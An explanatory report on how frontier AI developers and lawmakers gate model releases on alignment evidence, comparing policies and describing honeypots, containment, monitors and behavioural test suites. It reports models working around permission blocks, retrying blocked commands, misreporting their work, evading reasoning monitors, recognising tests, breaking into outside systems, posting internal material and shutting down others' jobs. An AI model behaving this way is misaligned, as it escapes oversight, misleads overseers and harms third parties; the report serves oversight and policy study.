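# Gating the release of frontier AI models on alignment evidence

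## What is a deployment gate, and what counts as alignment evidence?

A deployment gate is a decision point at which a new AI model is released more widely only if stated evidence meets a stated bar. Gates matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which are developed by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For several years developers have tested these models for dangerous skills, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. A more recent concern is whether a model deceives the people it works for or gains unauthorized access to finish a task. Alignment evidence is evidence about what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do.

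In late September 2026, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

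### From training to general release

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers save versions of the model during training, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Companies differ in what they do next with a promising checkpoint, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives a typical order. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Outside access often starts with a limited release to chosen partners. General release, to the public or to all paying customers, comes last and may not happen at all. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023)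 explain the reasoning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The developer increases the model's exposure to the world as evidence of its safety builds up, and small early deployments supply part of that evidence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such route. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic held back the first usable checkpoint for 24 hours of alignment testing, then opened it to staff on 24 February 2026. In April it gave the model to a small number of partners that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only. It decided against general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

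Internal deployment also carries risks, because an agent working inside a developer may have access to credentials, source code and running experiments. Shevlane and colleagues suggested in 2023 that even coding assistants for a company's own researchers could require evaluation before use. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the news site Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk. A developer can therefore set a gate before any expansion of access, and the public launch may be the last of several gates.

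The model may also change between gates, and test results apply only to the snapshot tested. For Claude Mythos Preview, human experts ran their biological tests on an earlier snapshot because these tests take a long time. Anthropic then compared automated scores across snapshots to argue that the earlier one had comparable abilities. Results about conduct are harder to carry over between versions. All the severe incidents that Anthropic reports involved earlier versions, and it changed the training several times in response.

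Shevlane and colleagues proposed that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before release, including the access window, which is how long an outside evaluator can use the model. The developer's own validation period is the time it sets aside for testing, repair and retesting. A waiting period is a fixed minimum delay that applies whatever the tests show. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models.

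### The parts of a gate

Suppose a developer has trained Heron, a coding agent that writes and runs software on its own, and wants 300 of its engineers to use it. Heron and its numbers are invented. Before testing begins, the developer writes down six things.

| Part of the gate | Heron's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | As a monitored coding agent on company systems, Heron does not work around permission blocks |
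| Evidence | 20,000 replayed sessions, 500 honeypot tests, ten days of red-teaming |
| Bar | No confirmed workaround and no attempt to hide one |
| Decision-maker | A review board that does not report to the product team |
| Default if the evidence is unclear | Access stays as it is |
| Consequence of failure | Heron goes back to training, and the new checkpoint repeats every test |

In a deployment replay, testers run the new model on records of real past use instead of invented scenarios. A honeypot test is a simulated situation with a forbidden shortcut, used to see whether the model takes it. In red-teaming, skilled people, sometimes helped by other models, try to provoke bad behaviour by any means they can think of.

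Heron takes the forbidden shortcut in none of the 500 honeypot tests, but in 140 of them it remarks in its written reasoning that the situation looks staged. This is called evaluation awareness, and it undermines the result, because good behaviour when a model suspects it is being watched is weak evidence that it will behave well when it doesn't. Heron's board cannot tell whether the model meets the bar, so the default applies and Heron stays with the test team. Real developers also face this problem. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, Anthropic found evidence in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

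The replay then shows a session in which Heron was refused permission to edit a file and made the edit through a different tool. The developer had listed this as an escalation criterion, a finding chosen in advance that requires the developer to report upward, restrict access, pause or roll back. Engineers change the training and produce a new checkpoint, which goes through all the tests again. It passes and shows few signs of suspicion in the honeypots, so the board opens it to the 300 engineers.

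*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer must claim that the system is safe enough, not just that the team used the best available tests, and must state the conditions under which the claim holds. Heron's pass covers 300 monitored engineers, so a release to customers would need a new claim. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, and the same default kept Heron with the test team. Had the default been to release a system unless someone proved it dangerous, the unclear honeypot result would have counted as a pass.

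The bar is harder to set because Heron's developer counts events in tests, while the public cares about harm. As an illustration only, Buhl and colleagues treat a risk as unacceptable if an event that kills at least 1,000 people has a yearly probability of one in ten million or more. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example ceiling on the probability that a system causes a catastrophe during its time in operation. A count of clean test sessions alone does not give such a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, which helps explain why companies first based their bars on capability.

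### Capability, alignment and safeguard evidence

Capability evidence shows whether Heron can get round a permission block when someone tells it to, and alignment evidence shows whether it does so unasked. Safeguard evidence shows whether the monitor would catch it. More generally, safeguard evidence covers the protections around a model, such as whether filters block dangerous requests, whether monitoring detects misconduct, and whether a sandbox contains the model.

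Testers gather evidence of capability and alignment in different ways. To measure capability, they look for the most a model can do, since one success is enough to show that it can do something. Anthropic, for example, ran its automated biological tests on several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and reported the highest score. One good run shows very little about alignment, because the developer needs assurance across a wide range of settings, including ones nobody thought to test. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of an agent that says it does not object to being shut down, which is no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to preserve itself.

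A good result on one kind of evidence cannot substitute for another kind. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation study of criminal behaviour by AI agents, compared two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two executed each turn almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity to do excessive harm. When researchers questioned the models afterwards, both refused at high rates under the stronger framing, so the interviews did not reveal which agent was more harmful. A developer who relied on capability scores or interviews to choose the safer model could therefore have picked the wrong one.

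Industry practice reflects this separation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, published a guide to capability testing, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which expressly excludes methods for determining alignment and for assessing new safeguards. Anthropic later released one underlying model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). When two products share a model in this way, findings about the model are relevant to both, but the developer has to test each configuration's safeguards as users will encounter them.

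Some skills are relevant to all three questions. Evading a monitor is a capability, but Anthropic measures it as part of its alignment assessment because a clean monitoring record is weaker evidence if the model is good at evading monitors.

### Why "it cannot do serious harm" stopped being enough

For weaker models, developers could replace most alignment evidence with what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. A red team lists the ways in which users or the model itself might cause a catastrophe, and designs simpler tasks that anyone using those methods would have to be able to do. Developers then train the model specifically on those tasks. If it still fails, and the red team has not overlooked a better method, the model cannot cause the catastrophe whatever its tendencies, so developers don't need to know whether it is honest.

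The inability argument no longer works once the model succeeds at the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its release therefore can't be justified by inability in those areas. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn next to control arguments, which claim that safeguards would stop the harm, and then to trustworthiness arguments, which claim that the model will behave well even though it could do otherwise. Both kinds of argument become harder to make as models grow more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

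Trustworthiness is also hard to establish by testing alone. Clymer and colleagues name two obstacles. One is distribution shift, where conditions in use differ from those in the test. The other is "black swans", inputs too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur among many users.

Better alignment does not guarantee lower risk either. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially all available measures, but still rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It compares the model to a mountain guide whose greater skill leads to harder climbs, where the added danger can outweigh the added caution. A more capable model can do more damage when it errs, its work is harder for users to follow, and users are tempted to supervise it less. Expected harm is N × p × h, where N is the number of tasks, p is the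 share in which the model misbehaves, and h is the average harm when it does. If a new model halves p, but users give it three times as many tasks and each lapse does four times the damage, expected harm rises sixfold. A limit on p that was adequate for the old model is then too lenient for the new one.

Researchers asked early for evidence of how models behave. Shevlane and colleagues proposed alignment evaluations in May 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended assessing both a model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is. Companies' frontier-safety policies, which began to appear in September 2023, relied mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted such thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. Google DeepMind's policy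 covered misalignment, but it also used capability levels to do so. Gates based on a model's conduct came later. In February 2026, Anthropic conducted a 24-hour review, its first before a model's widespread internal use. OpenAI tightened its alignment requirements after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

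### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides at a gate can err by passing a misaligned model or by holding back a sound one. Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos Preview shows how the first error can happen. The reviewers found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended internal use, but staff then observed a few dozen significant incidents. One early version publicly posted internal technical material against a user's intent, and another shut down colleagues' evaluation jobs along with the one it was told to end. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to reckless pursuit of assigned tasks rather than hidden aims. At that stage, the damage fell mostly on Anthropic, which had made the decision.

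Models can harm outsiders before they are released. KTVU lists intrusions into other organisations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all of which came to light between July and September 2026. Several happened during cybersecurity tests, before any decision on public release, and the affected organisations had no part in the decision to run the models.

Holding back a sound model first hurts its developer, through lost sales and idle staff. Eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, Scripps News reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written of "costly delays" from setbacks in launching models. Users also lose, including defenders who could have used the model to repair software. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, which would harm far more than one company.

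A developer that decides alone therefore has a reason to favor release, because it bears most of the harm from a delay but only part of the harm from a bad release. Lawsuits, investigations and lost trust give it reasons for caution, but they come later. A wrongful release is also easier to detect than a wrongful block, because it may cause an incident. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell, for example, whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused trouble if released.

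Given the same evidence, a stricter release standard lets through fewer misaligned models but also blocks more aligned ones. Only more informative tests can reduce both errors at once. A developer can end a delay later but can't undo a harm such as data theft. This favours waiting when the evidence is unclear, provided the developer uses the extra time to run tests that could change the decision.

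## What must a frontier model pass before release today?

In late 2026, a developer releasing a frontier model in the United States or the European Union has to follow its own published safety policy and disclose certain information about the model and its risks, as the law requires. It does not need a licence. Most of the policies set fairly precise capability thresholds but are much less precise about alignment. They may call for evidence of how a model behaves, but they rarely set a level of deception or unauthorised action that would block its release.

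### Anthropic's written argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, names four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns the automation of research. The fourth, for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", is the closest the policy comes to a gate on alignment.

A system reaches that threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and hide its actions well enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence used to judge it.

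For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry and what it plans to do on its own. For misalignment, the recommended industry standard is a "strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rely on the limits of a model's abilities. As models become more capable, the developer will probably need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

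Under its own, shorter plan for this threshold, Anthropic will describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It also expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee it, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. Its firm duty is therefore to report, and the policy names no alignment test a model must pass or rate of misconduct it must stay below. If Heron, the invented coding agent, belonged to Anthropic, its edit to a forbidden file would count as evidence but would not automatically block anything.

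Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each release, and they cover its public models and its riskier internal ones. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. For a model in internal use, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than its predecessors. Staff may therefore work with such a model for weeks before an analysis appears. Anthropic does review models before internal deployment, as it did for 24 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, but the policy sets no minimum test at that point.

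The written argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes eight claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic rates it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so the case depends heavily on such misalignment being absent.

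Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judges hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line alone, and reaches its stronger verdict by combining them. For example, if two independent lines of evidence each cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of four, together they cut the odds by a factor of sixteen. That combined figure is too optimistic if both lines would fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. Anthropic lists more widespread evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument.

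Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. The officer is responsible for carrying out the policy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, holds the post, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

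Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

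### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on paper. In them, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Once a model reached the capability threshold of fully automating entry-level AI research work, Anthropic also had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

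On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

The new version dropped Anthropic's commitment to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, it argued, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

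The person who led the rewrite defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, arguing that some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. He concedes that the old policy easily gave the impression of a commitment to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also supports the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but that the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the policy and how other companies react.

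Nathan Calvin, whose complaints Zvi sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic kept a promise to stop, but now they have to judge an argument, parts of which Anthropic may redact.

Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

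- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. Anthropic must then delay until it matches their protections.

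Neither duty applies if a rival is close behind and careless. That is also when competitive pressure is greatest.

The threshold itself became an open question in November 2026. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically and automation is a plausible cause. "Dramatically" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the pace, the yearly gain is about 81-fold (9 × 9).

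On 10 November, Anthropic told the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on what Anthropic had observed from current models. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

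Outside evidence also supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data from Anthropic. According to NDTV, METR found that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. NDTV also reports that METR believes AI assistance explains much of the acceleration. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the estimate. The policy also makes a different comparison, between the current pace and the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI.

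Past the threshold, Anthropic plans more extensive alignment work. It will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Its alignment assessments will draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and it will use red-teaming to check whether its auditing methods catch problems. At least one outside expert will review the Risk Report. The plan still does not specify any result that would count as failing.

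The determination probably does not also oblige Anthropic to delay anything. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, and although that rating uses a different scale, it makes it hard to claim clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in version 3.1. It did so at the end of November, although accounts differ on what it paused. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A voluntary pause can last as long as a compulsory one, but the company can also decide when the reasons for it no longer apply.

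### OpenAI's thresholds and stage reviews

OpenAI has two overlapping gates. The older one, its Preparedness Framework, depends on how capable a model is. The second version, from April 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a "Critical" model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In biology, for example, a High model meaningfully helps a novice create a known threat, while a Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

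OpenAI's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, bars the company from deploying a model rated High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model rated Critical, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Misalignment is not one of the three areas, so a model that regularly misled its users but stayed below High in all of them would not trigger these safeguards. The framework addresses alignment indirectly, once a model is dangerous enough for its own misconduct to cause severe harm.

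OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first time OpenAI concluded that a model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore had to guard against criminals using the model and unauthorised attacks by the model itself. To address the second risk, it called for a "very high standard for alignment" and monitoring that could quickly detect and contain misconduct.

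OpenAI's evidence included tests in which an automated reviewer refused Astra permission to do something, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. In honeypot tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra made no forbidden attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them in 56% of tests. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Because a score of zero would meet any threshold, we can't tell from the decision what rate of misconduct OpenAI would have tolerated.

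The newer gate is a scheme OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, which places safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each review covers the model and its safeguards together, and the balance between the two changes at each stage.

During research, OpenAI assumes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment. It trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in virtual machines, and cuts off the whole computing cluster from the internet. To test this containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach. At this stage the evidence is mostly about whether the containment holds, although OpenAI also evaluates how the models behave.

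Internal deployment removes much of that containment. Employees can give a model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the scheme by the Chinese news site IT之家. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring, with particular attention to evaded restrictions and leaked data. IT之家 also describes a "Control Room" from which OpenAI can halt further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. Such a control makes a failed review easier to enforce, because staff don't have to build a shutdown mechanism for each project.

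Once a model is deployed externally, many of the people directing it are outside OpenAI. For Astra, OpenAI added automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If a customer's own software is calling the model directly, the task stops instead.

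The scheme is less clear about who decides. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This wording doesn't specify which decisions go to either body. Under the April 2025 framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

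The alignment bar is also unclear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the five kinds of failure that the GPT-6.2 system cards cover: getting round restrictions, misleading users, taking improper actions such as exposing sensitive data, carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the company's published rules of behaviour. The list describes alignment evidence more specifically than the Preparedness Framework does, but it doesn't give a failure rate at which a model would have to stay at its current stage.

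OpenAI is also moving toward a gate within training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI aspired to bring these documents up to the standard of a safety case eventually, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's November scheme lists safety cases among the processes the company has since introduced.

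In August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card still used the High and Critical levels in November.

OpenAI's commitment has an exception for competition, as Anthropic's does. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that its reviews can stop a release. But OpenAI hasn't published the standard a model must meet, so outsiders can't tell how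 far Astra fell short or whether a similar result would stop the next model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds specifically for misalignment. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defines them by ability, so a model can reach one without ever having deceived anyone. A model reaches a threshold if it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that it might seriously undermine human control.

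When a model reaches one of DeepMind's thresholds, the company prepares a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find that case adequate before general release. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, DeepMind extends this approach to large-scale internal use. The framework does not set a maximum rate of deception, so the reviewers have to judge how much deception is acceptable.

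*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) describes Meta's Frontier AI Framework as covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The framework defines its thresholds by how far a model would uniquely enable one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level if it cannot reduce the risk. That is a stronger commitment than many policies contain, but it depends on what people could do with the model. The framework has no category for misalignment, so it doesn't set a standard for a model's honesty.

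xAI did publish a number. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe. Outsiders can check a bar of this kind, since they can run the benchmark themselves. It is also extremely lenient. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass, and a good score would reveal little about whether the model exceeds its permissions when it works as an agent.

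The limit may no longer apply. The framework is more than a year old, and it is unconfirmed whether xAI applied the same limit to its 2026 models. Even in 2025, the framework's introduction described its thresholds and metrics as ones that xAI "may utilize". *Common Elements* counted xAI among nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development.

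### What the law adds

Company policies came first and, as GovAI notes, served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws adopted much of the policies' emphasis on capability.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, those large enough to affect society as a whole. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

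Under the Code, a developer must submit a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It describes the model and its intended behaviour, the risk assessment and the safeguards. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. A developer acting in good faith may send an interim report and complete it within 15 business days.

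The Code comes closer to requiring alignment evidence than the American laws do. Every signatory must assess four risks, including loss of control over a model, and the Code lists deception and resistance to oversight among the tendencies to consider. It also suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. However, signatories must define their risk levels by what a model can do, and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A developer can therefore comply without stating a limit on misconduct by the model.

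Signatories promise to go ahead only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable, and the AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally might evade oversight. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law does not define an assessment result that would make a release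 illegal.

SB 53 requires developers to report some kinds of model misconduct after they happen. Developers must notify the state if a model deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The usual deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

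SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, so it can make voluntary promises enforceable if the developer includes them in that framework. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in compliance frameworks that are separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zvi, Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than that policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, the state could not use the compliance framework to enforce the policy's stronger promises.

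California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can make careless releases more expensive, but it begins after the incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law drops that ban and follows California's approach, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028, but developers do not need an auditor's approval to release a model. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block releases, which Mathur describes, would go further than any of these state laws.

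### The gates compared

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table relies on the 2025 versions of their policies.

| Gate | Trigger | Alignment evidence required | Who decides | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Regular Risk Reports, plus a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model | Alignment evaluations and an argument about sabotage risk; no stated bar | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, by the company's choice; a duty to delay depends on competitors |
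| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High or Critical capability in one of three areas | None in general; a "very high standard" for Astra at Critical cyber level, without a number | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Yes, until safeguards are sufficient; OpenAI may relax them if rivals do less |
| OpenAI, stage reviews | Move from research to internal or external deployment | Evidence of aligned behaviour and working safeguards; no published bar | OpenAI; the advisory group and board committee may be involved | Yes, under company policy |
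| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level, including levels for misalignment | A safety case; no maximum rate of deception | A corporate governance body | Yes, under company policy |
| Meta | Ability to enable a listed cyber, chemical or biological scenario | None | Company leadership | Yes, under company policy, but not for misalignment |
| xAI | Planned deployment | Dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK; current status unconfirmed | The company | Yes, under company policy |
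| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | Assessment of loss-of-control risk; limits on propensities are optional | The developer first; the Commission can intervene | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| California SB 53 | A new frontier model from a large developer | Published framework and risk summary; no stated bar | The developer | No, it requires disclosure and compliance with the developer's own framework |
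| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | The developer | No, it requires disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | No known bar for alignment | The developer, subject to audit | No, an audit is not a release permit |

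## Which alignment checks are made, and what can each one show?

Developers use several kinds of alignment check because each covers only part of what a model might do. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it also offers with stricter safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1. Its staff read hundreds of transcripts, generated tens of thousands more in targeted tests, and screened training records for cheating, which took "many person-days" of expert time. Some of this testing ran alongside training, so the checks delay a release by less than the total time they take.

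### Scripted behavioural suites

In a scripted suite, testers choose a behaviour to look for and build a setting in which it could occur. They run the model through that setting many times and count the runs in which it misbehaves. Some runs in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begin at the point where the model must choose how to act. In one test, each run starts just after an automated reviewer has blocked a command. The model passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries something similar or exploits a gap in the reviewer's setup. Astra never tried to get round the block. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, which lets a model think longest, failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying.

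A companion test replaced the reviewer with barriers in the work environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra had a perfect record on the reviewer test, even though most people would say both tests cover the same rule against working around a refusal. A test suite can therefore support claims about the situations it includes, and about which of two models does better in them. It can't show that a model respects restrictions in general, as OpenAI also cautions.

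OpenAI tests honesty in a similar way. It gave the models coding tasks meant to elicit false reports, such as claims to have verified work they had not checked. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI removed the search tool from a task that needed one, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to leave the problem out of its report. Because OpenAI picked these tasks to provoke dishonesty, the results don't show how often either model misleads ordinary users.

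A test suite loses its value if the model has trained on it. OpenAI built the reviewer and barrier tests after Astra had finished training. Anthropic generally keeps the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios it uses in training out of its alignment tests.

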